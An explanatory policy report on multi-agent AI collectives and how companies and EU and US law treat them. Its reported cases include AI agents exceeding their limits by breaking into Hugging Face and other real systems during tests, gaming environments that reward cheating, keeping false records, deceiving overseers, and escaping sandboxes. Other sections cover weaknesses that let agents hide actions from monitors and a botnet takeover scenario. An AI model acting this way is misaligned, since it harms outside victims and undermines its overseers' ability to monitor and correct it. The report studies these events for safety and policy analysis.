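Their simplest example has two agents that share one payoff. Imagine that each must choose file format A or B for a joint project. Different formats are useless, and B works better than A:

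| | Second agent picks A | Second agent picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks A** | 1 | 0 |
| **First agent picks B** | 0 | 2 |

Suppose each agent picks whatever is best given the other's choice. The detailed model then has two stable outcomes, one where both agents use B and one where both use A. Both using A is stable because an agent that switched alone would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. A single agent choosing both formats would always pick B for both. Because the two models allow different outcomes, the pair doesn't count as one agent, even though its members want the same thing.

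Now suppose each agent expects the other to adapt to its choice. A would lead to a payoff of 1 and B to a payoff of 2, so both pick B. The two models now agree, and the pair counts as one agent. Whether a shared goal unites a group therefore depends on how its members reason about each other. Jørgensen and colleagues note that the reasoning rule may matter especially for AI agents, which may deal with copies of themselves.

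Another of their examples shows a group with a goal that neither member has. In a common type of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor's goal is a high prediction, and the critic's goal is an accurate one. Suppose one button pays out 30% of the time and another 60%. The critic learns these rates, and the actor presses the second button. If someone raises the first button's rate to 80%, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches. Both choices can be predicted by treating the pair as a single agent whose goal is the payout, although neither part pursues the payout itself.

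The same members can behave more or less like a single agent depending on their group's rules. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries that voted on pollution levels, then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this cut the error by 88.6% when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9.3% when a random citizen decided. A designer worried about collective agents might avoid rules that combine members' wishes smoothly, but the group would probably act less coherently, since groups usually adopt such rules to act coherently.

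The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be an agent in any interesting sense if its members never adjust their behaviour to circumstances. This offers limited reassurance, because developers want agents that adjust.

Nobody has yet applied the test to a large group of language-model agents, though Jørgensen and colleagues suggest doing so. It could help with the dispute over whether the July attackers were one swarm or many copies. An experimenter could rerun such a group in a sealed environment, tell some members that no scorer exists, and see whether the whole group changes course as a single agent would. But the test measures only behaviour, so a pass wouldn't show whether the group acted as one because its members exchanged messages or because they were alike.

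### SingularityNET and Moltbook

Most of the collectives that researchers have studied closely had one owner, so they provide little evidence about a patchwork that forms among strangers. Two real networks are closer to such a patchwork. Ben Goertzel and others founded SingularityNET in 2017 as a marketplace where developers sell AI services and one service can buy work from another. It keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The marketplace resembles Drexler's services joined by the kind of market that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Montes and Goertzel among earlier accounts of distributed AGI, but they give no measurements from the marketplace. A catalogue of services would become a patchwork only if the services regularly combined on tasks that none could do alone.

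Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post, grew much faster. It opened in January 2026 and had over a million registered agents within days, according to the essay *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*. The agents debated philosophy, exchanged technical tips, drafted a constitution and invented a parody religion called Crustafarianism. The economist Alex Tabarrok took this as a sign that superintelligence was emerging as a network rather than a machine.

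The essay, which appeared shortly after the launch, is more sceptical. It points out that most of the agents were copies of the same Claude model running on the same software, OpenClaw, and concludes that Moltbook was not a patchwork AGI. The apparent culture could have been one model's tendencies repeated many times. The site also didn't verify identities, settle disputes or watch for new group behaviour, so it lacked most of the safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues recommend.

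Evans and colleagues call platforms like Moltbook "embryonic glimpses" of a society of agents, and Hyland and colleagues treat Moltbook as an early warning about unstructured interaction. Neither paper reports a test of whether the network could do more than its members. The agents' posts show that they will talk to and imitate each other at very large scale, but one copy of Claude could easily write a constitution or invent a joke religion.

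Moltbook also shows that a network can have many owners but very little variety. A better test of the patchwork hypothesis would connect agents with different tools, data and permissions, and give them tasks from many fields. It would compare the network with its best member, given the same total budget and access to the same tools. If that member did as well, the network would have added only access, which the owners could have given directly to one agent.

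## What AI companies chose after the July 2026 attack

The largest collectives so far have each belonged to one company, so the spread of networking depends mostly on what a few companies decide. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, those companies had a clear reason to reconsider running agents in groups. If the danger was ever going to make them stop, the second half of 2026 was a likely time.

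### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI began shutting down its ExploitGym tests on 19 July and quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused any work in its research clusters that let a leading model run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

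On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

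OpenAI restarted that large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but still held back some smaller experiments. The model that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem had also been in training since 28 August, so it probably came from the same run. The mathematical effort began on 1 September, four days after the restart and about six weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. It grew to about 10,000 agents.

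OpenAI began a wider pause later that month. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it on 26 September, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Its later statement, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, describes a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

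OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its leading models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It now bars the models from the internet during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company then paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the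 safeguards in a 186-page report.

Starting in April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had finished by early summer, so this effort was not a response to the July attack.

### What the companies were trying to fix

None of these pauses targeted multi-agent work. In August, OpenAI gave monitoring, alignment and containment as its reasons for pausing. In its report on the attack, OpenAI wrote that communication between agents "is not problematic behavior on its own" and that it trains and deploys systems whose agents talk to each other. But it objected to agents with different tasks finding their own way to collaborate.

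OpenAI's new rules require monitoring when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing, and whenever Astra uses tools. The requirement depends on how capable the model is and what it can reach, so a single agent and a group of 10,000 need the same kind of monitoring. OpenAI's changes to training for groups are meant to make agents distrust unauthorised instructions and resist persuasive peers. This suggests that OpenAI plans to keep using collectives, since it would otherwise have little use for such training.

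Anthropic blames its own incidents on motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that it was on the real internet, and on a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Either can occur in a single agent. Anthropic decided which environments to pause based on how risky they were and whether a model could cheat in them. Both companies also have training environments that reward cheating, and Anthropic tested the effect by training a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the company's released models did not behave as badly. If flawed rewards are the main cause, fixing them would make both single agents and groups safer, and a company could reasonably keep using both.

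During the September pause, OpenAI checked its repairs by having teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it fixed what they found, and that no agent found an easy route to the internet that also hid its activity from the monitors. Testing defences with a collective seems sensible if an attack may come from one, but it also gives a cautious company another reason to keep its collectives running.

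The monitoring may still be too slow for a large group. In DeepMind's mathematics experiment, agents used a cheat on all 34 remaining problems within 27 minutes. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) describes an automatic pause after that, but OpenAI's own August text says the teams are expected to stop the activity themselves. Anthropic's new tool for its test environments instead blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

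### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In August, while parts of its training were on hold, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. That is about three times as many as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many of the agents worked together, and agents that each helped one engineer would not be a collective.

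Anthropic monitors AI agents on the assumption that they could act as a group. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the monitoring system is meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. An automatic monitor checks every action before it runs. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50, or one in 2,000. Human oversight at this scale therefore depends almost entirely on how well the automatic monitors select the transcripts that people see.

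Much of this work goes into building the next models. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction in over 90% of the research, but it doesn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. These are the company's own ratings, and they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done.

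### Faster AI research

For an AI company, research is probably the most valuable use of a collective, because finishing one experiment sooner lets the next one start sooner.

OpenAI's Noam Brown doubts that collectives will make AI research a hundred times faster soon, but doesn't rule out a threefold gain. Ord's estimate of the parallelisation exponent, λ = 0.5 to 0.7, helps show how much harder the larger gain would be. If $N$ times as many agents work $N^{\lambda}$ times as fast, tripling the pace takes $3^{1/\lambda}$ times as many agents, or about 5 to 9 times. A hundredfold gain takes $100^{1/\lambda}$ times as many, or about 720 to 10,000 times. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would have to grow to roughly 150,000 to 270,000 for a threefold gain, and to about 22 million to 300 million for a hundredfold gain.

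Even a threefold gain may be optimistic, because agents still have to wait for experiments. If a third of a project's time is spent on training runs that can't be shortened, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to three, however many agents join. Adding agents also takes up chips that the company could otherwise use for those experiments.

Ord applied λ to a more dramatic possibility, often called an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI in an increasingly fast loop. The growth models that λ comes from give a condition for this. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, and let β measure how much harder further progress becomes as $A$ rises. The growth rate of $A$ is then

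$$g = c\,N^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose the company has a fixed number of chips, and that software twice as good lets it run twice as many agents on them. Then $N$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, doubling the quality of the software raises the growth rate by about 15%. If β is 0.8, the same doubling lowers it by about 13%, and progress continues but slows down. Collectives can determine whether progress accelerates only if β lies in a fairly narrow range. If AI research gets harder very quickly, a λ of 0.7 won't be enough for progress to accelerate, and if it gets harder very slowly, a λ of 0.5 will be enough.

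Neither number is settled. Understanding AI notes that λ may rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate. It also suggests that λ may already be higher for AI research than for other work, because teams have helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how full automation would affect AI capabilities.

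Even without an intelligence explosion, a developer whose research goes three times as fast as its rival's does in four months what takes the rival a year. The rival then has a strong reason to use collectives too, even if both companies would prefer that neither did. Rumours alone can have this effect, as when OpenAI set its agents on the Millennium problems after hearing about Anthropic's models. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety work in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race", because less conscientious people would replace any company that stopped (quoted in *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

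The pressure evidently allows short delays. OpenAI paused in August while Anthropic was saying it didn't need to, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a method that its rivals will keep using for years.

### Amodei's warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that companies should slow down together. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since about the summer, AI had begun to contribute much more to building its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had acted as what he calls a "fanatically devoted collective". He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers)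 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His description of the July agents goes further than the evidence, since many of those that gave up their runs believed the runs had already failed. But his argument only requires agents, fanatical or not, that will break into systems for the sake of a task and tell each other how, and the July agents did both.

It is much more doubtful that such a group could take over the internet. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that security experts question the scenario because the internet is fragmented and an AI botnet would need a lot of resources. The need for resources seems important, since most hijacked computers presumably can't run a large model. The agents would have to keep using the developer's chips, where the developer could switch them off, or seize data centres with suitable chips. But a group could do serious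 damage without controlling the whole internet, since disrupting a few widely used providers could affect banks, airlines and hospitals at once.

Amodei's period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right. In November 2026 some people blamed AI for failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. Investigators and the companies traced the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, and reported no sign of malicious AI.

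### Slowing down together

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second would probably require the US government to exempt companies from parts of competition law, which can forbid rivals from coordinating.

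He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers had nothing suitable to study. Current models show the relevant faults, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. This argument is more persuasive than a general appeal for caution because it gives a specific use for the time. It still depends on the work succeeding within that time, and on current models having faults that resemble those of their more capable successors.

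In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that Amodei was right.

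President Trump rejected the idea. He called fears about the technology "a hoax", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He thinks people want to stop American progress because the country is far ahead of China. Amodei also wants to preserve that lead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him calling it the "breathing room" that democracies need to pace themselves, and says he considers a global pause unlikely. The two men disagree about how to use the lead. If China is a year behind, American companies can spend some of that year on safety and still be ahead, but if it is only weeks behind, Trump's objection is much stronger.

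Others accept that some restraint is necessary but don't want governments to impose a slower pace. Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, argued that companies would pace AI safely themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. There is some evidence that companies can restrain themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work when no law required it.

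But the companies stopped after their models had broken into other people's systems, and they had missed important warnings. Anthropic admitted in September that its checks on unreleased models had not revealed misalignment this severe. In October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A company that sets its own pace can respond only to the problems it finds, so there is good reason to use outside evaluators whether or not companies should slow down.

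### When a developer might decline

A developer that thinks only of its own interests should decline to network its agents when

$$C + pD > V + R.$$

Here $C$ is the extra cost of running the group safely, $p$ is the chance of a serious incident, and $D$ is how much of the damage the developer has to pay for. $V$ is the value of an earlier or better result, and $R$ is the business the developer would lose to rivals that kept using collectives.

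Computing costs alone are unlikely to change the decision at the leading companies. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. At that ratio, monitoring the Navier–Stokes run would add $1.3 million to its list price of $6.5 million. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million of computation to investigate the July attack, about the price of one or two such runs. Delays to its best models probably cost OpenAI more than monitoring or the investigation. But for ordinary jobs with no deadline, many of the matched tests suggest that cost may already be reason enough to use one agent.

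Liability could matter far more. Suppose a large run has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident. The risk adds $150,000 to the cost of the run if the developer expects to pay $15 million for an incident, but $10 million if it expects to pay $1 billion, which is more than the whole Navier–Stokes run would cost at list prices. Most of the damage in Amodei's scenario would fall on other people, so a developer has little financial reason to consider it unless a court or an insurer makes it pay. Developers may not have to pay at present. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the law on hacking by AI is unclear because the offence requires someone to break in knowingly.

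Customers affect both sides of the inequality, because many want faster results but they also have to put up with the safeguards. OpenAI warns that its monitor may stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Large groups of agents would run into this more often. At the rate Anthropic reported for its own agents, a job on which 100 agents each made 1,000 decisions would have about two actions blocked. Some of those blocks would be justified, but a business might prefer one slower agent if agents in a group often had to wait for one that the monitor had stopped. A serious failure at a bank or hospital would probably make customers more cautious than developers' warnings would.

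An agreement between rivals would reduce $R$, because a company that held back would no longer lose business to the others. But the agreement would have to cover networking. The proposals so far concern how fast companies make models more capable, and none of Amodei's three steps limits how many agents a company may run or whether those agents may talk to each other. If companies agreed only to train new models more slowly, they could still run more copies of the models they already had. Networking would then be one of the main ways left to get ahead, so a slowdown in training might make collectives more common.

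## How laws and safety rules treat a collective

Most existing law, like the proposals for a slower pace, sets no limit on how many agents a company may connect. A rule on AI can apply to a model, a system built around a model, the company that develops it, or an incident. None of the main European and American rules on advanced AI appears to create a duty for connecting agents to each other. These rules cover a collective only for other reasons, such as how much computation went into training its model or how much harm it causes.

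### What the EU counts

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task, pose a *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", as quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Under *Article 51*, tests and benchmarks can establish whether a model has these capabilities. The law also presumes that a model has them if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company can contest this by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk.

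A rough calculation shows how a collective compares with that threshold. Assume that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof has 100 billion active parameters, meaning the weights it uses for each token. OpenAI has not published the real number. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so the 130 billion tokens of output took

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times (1.3 \times 10^{11}) = 2.6 \times 10^{22}$$

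operations. That is roughly 0.3% of the threshold, and it would take nearly 400 such runs to match it. The true total was higher, because the agents also read a lot of text. But even a run a thousand times larger would not count, since the threshold covers only training. Ten thousand copies of a model have the same training behind them as one copy. Training a model to cooperate presumably does count, so a developer that trains agents in groups moves closer to the threshold by doing so.

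This makes little difference to the largest companies, whose leading models very likely pass the threshold anyway, but it matters more for small models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model that Wang and colleagues tested, on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or half the threshold. In their tests, teams of ten Qwen agents sometimes did better than GPT-5.6 Sol agents at the same cost. A team of small models might therefore do the work of a model that the law presumes to be high-impact, even though the presumption wouldn't cover the small model.

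The European Commission, the EU's executive, can bring in such a model by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission must consider. The first items are the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used for training, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's benchmark results, its autonomy and "scalability", the tools it can use, and how many people use it. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The list doesn't mention groups, though "scalability" could perhaps cover how much a model gains from extra copies. The Commission could add groups without rewriting the Act, because it can update the criteria itself, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*.

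The largest collectives so far may have fallen outside the Act for a different reason. IAPP explains that the Act covers only models that a company places on the EU market, and excludes models used for research before that. The Navier–Stokes model and the research model behind most of the July agents were both unreleased, so on a literal reading the Act might cover neither.

The Act also has rules for systems, which seem to fit a collective better. A group of agents that screens job applicants would presumably count as one recruitment system, whatever its size. But these rules cover only listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed them until December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Rules for AI in products such as medical devices follow in August 2028. A group that proves theorems or takes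 a hacking test would probably fall outside both sets of rules.

### American states and the White House accord

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some states have passed their own. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists California's and New York's among the laws that focus on how leading developers build and release models.

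When it passed in 2025, California's SB 53 applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also assess the risks of using their models internally and regularly send the state a summary. SB 53 is therefore more useful than the EU Act for a case like the Navier–Stokes run, because developers must assess these risks even if the model isn't on the market.

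SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. Most involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In July, several hundred agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently without causing any such harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' false records might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that they don't, so the attack didn't clearly trigger the duty to report.

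New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. If a law ties duties to a developer and its model, running more copies of the model doesn't add duties, though it may make an incident more likely.

A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act also covers only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democratic representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that her version would also require audits when AI helps build new models with little human involvement. Such a rule would cover some collectives because of the work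 they do, regardless of how many agents they had.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement.

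One promise in the accord, directly relevant to the July attack, is that each company will ensure "its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This applies to 700 agents as much as to one. But a company could try to keep the promise by testing one agent at a time, and the four commitments don't mention messages between agents. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company and its auditor decide whether to examine groups of agents. The companies have agreed to meet and set standards, and could add such tests then.

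### Tests of groups, identifiers and limits on access

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think rules aimed at models will become less effective as more capability comes from elsewhere. They call these additions "non-model gains". An *inference gain* comes from spending more computation when a model runs, a *systems gain* from the tools and software around it, and an *asset gain* from something most people can't get, such as classified data. A collective usually combines the first two, since it runs more copies and connects them with software.

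The argument is mainly about what a developer can learn about a model before releasing it. Tests before release will reveal most of the danger if training determines nearly everything the model can do, but if customers can make it much more capable by building something around it, the developer has to guess what they will build. Goemans and colleagues report that a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, including one of OpenAI's, when it used a new method of applying more computation to each answer. They add that a successful set-up is easy to copy, whereas a developer can keep a model's weights secret.

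One of their remedies is to test agents in groups. This is most clearly needed for rare behaviour. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would post a way around a safeguard on a shared board. A test with ten agents has about a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and the other 999 could then copy it. If the behaviour depends on the situation instead of chance, every copy of the agent might do it, and a small test would be enough if it recreated the situation. The July agents had spent days on tasks that were probably impossible, a situation that would have been easy to recreate with a few agents.

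Tests with many agents are expensive. At the Navier–Stokes run's list price of about $650 per agent, a comparable test would cost $6,500 with ten agents and $650,000 with 1,000. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, because finding the most it could ever do is becoming too hard. For a collective, a developer might test what an attacker could do in a week with $10,000, and then with $1 million. Such tests also give regulators something to measure besides training computation.

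Goemans and colleagues also recommend agent identifiers, which are unique labels that let people trace an action to a particular agent, and limits on access. Both work the same way for small and large models, so neither depends on a training threshold. Limits on access could prevent harm, whereas identifiers mostly help people investigate it afterwards.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that regulators should concentrate on models, because the underlying model still limits what any set-up can achieve. There is good evidence for this limit. Noam Brown gave multi-agent work less than a tenth of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, and matched tests suggest that teams mainly save time. Goemans and colleagues answer that they want to add to rules on models, not replace them, and that as cheap models improve, more people will be able to do dangerous things, even if the most dangerous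 things still need the best model. The time a team saves also matters for security, because if it finds a flaw in hours instead of days, defenders have less time to fix it.

Practical obstacles may be harder to overcome. Many companies build products on top of models, and it is difficult to tell which of them add dangerous capability. Cloud companies could look for unusual bursts of computation, but a burst may not stand out, and inspecting what customers run raises legal and privacy problems. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of their proposals may be unworkable. It seems easiest to start with tests of AI groups inside a developer, because the developer already has the model, the computers and the records.

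### When the agents have different owners

When agents from several organisations cause harm together, the developer of any one model may know very little about it. Australia's government commissioned a framework for such cases from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts collectives by the rules their members share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may join under an agreed set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The framework is guidance and doesn't commit the government to any policy.

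Its basic principle is that an identifiable party should answer for each agent, much as a manager answers for a team. In one example, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. During several days of negotiation, someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, then agrees to a price above $10,000. The mistake is the buyer's, but whether the deal stands depends on the marketplace's dispute process, and by then the seller may already have shipped the goods. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents confirm their authority just before committing, and that deals have a cooling-off period.

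Responsibility is harder to assign when each organisation has only its own records. Reid and colleagues recommend verifiable identities for all agents, a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a digital signature from each organisation on the record of what its agents did. A signature stops an organisation from later denying that it vouched for a record, though it doesn't prove that the record is true. Identifiers would also have to work across suppliers, and according to the framework, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could end up with incompatible systems.

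Even with perfect records, it may be impossible to identify who is at fault. In another example, several shops tell their agents to set prices that maximise profit. Each agent learns from the market that its rivals match every price cut and often follow a price rise, so all of them raise prices. The agents have not messaged each other, and no owner has asked for collusion. Something like this has already happened with simpler software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms.

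In such a case, identifiers would show which agent set which price, but the harm comes from all the agents together. Their owners profit from it, so they have little reason to look for or report it. Reid and colleagues would have the marketplace watch prices across all sellers and suspend agents whose prices move together. This would make the marketplace responsible for stopping the harm, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the customers. The framework covers who can apply which safeguard, so compensation falls to contract, negligence and competition law, which may be hard to apply to harm that nobody intended and no single agent caused.

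On the open internet, there may be no marketplace to complain to. An organisation can restrict its own agent and treat all others as hostile, but a victim may never find out who owned the agent that did the damage.

European regulators have at least made it harder for a company to blame its supplier. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes November 2026 guidelines that define the "deployer" of an AI system as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use it and how it is used, even if they have no technical control over it. The guidelines cover only duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output. If courts applied the same test to damage, a company that bought its agents ready-made would still be responsible for them, although the court would have to divide the blame among several such companies.

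No single owner can test the whole group, because the owners can't inspect one another's agents. Reid and colleagues propose shared test environments where organisations bring their agents together before and during real use. There may still be time to build these environments, because few of the companies the researchers consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents, except in programming.

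### Whether existing duties are enough

Developers can reply that the law already covers collectives, because they must assess their models' risks and report serious incidents however many agents are involved. The European Commission's response to the summer's incidents supports this. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and that its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since.

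Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that companies must always report incidents and that the Commission had received reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission evidently thinks that an incident can fall within its remit even when hundreds of agents took part. The EU's code of practice for these models also requires a company to decide who owns, monitors and checks each systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. A company that follows the code must therefore make someone responsible for the risks of its collectives, if it recognises those risks as systemic.

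The reply is most convincing when one company trains the model, runs all the agents and can see what they do. Even then, the company can report only what it has noticed. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press. After the July attack ended, OpenAI took a week to connect the attack to its own agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that criticises the most demanding duties for depending on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to check those declarations.

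It is also unclear whether a duty to assess a model's risks requires testing groups of agents. A company might test one agent thoroughly and consider the duty met. Such a test can mislead, as it did when the single agent rejected predatory lending but the team planned it. A regulator could settle this by stating that an assessment must cover the largest group the developer itself intends to run.

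The reply is much weaker when someone other than the developer builds the collective. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as General Reasoning plans to do with Avalon, it can't see how many copies people connect or what they use them for. If a group mixes models from several companies, each company can assess its own model, but none has a duty to assess the group. A developer whose model is below the training threshold may have no such duties, unless the Commission designates the model.

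The Commission could learn more about the largest collectives without any new law by adding two questions to the ones it already sends, asking how many agents a company runs together and whether the company has tested them at that scale. According to Uuk, the AI Act's advisory forum discussed AI agents on 16 November as a possible topic for its work, but had not yet chosen between them and AI companions.
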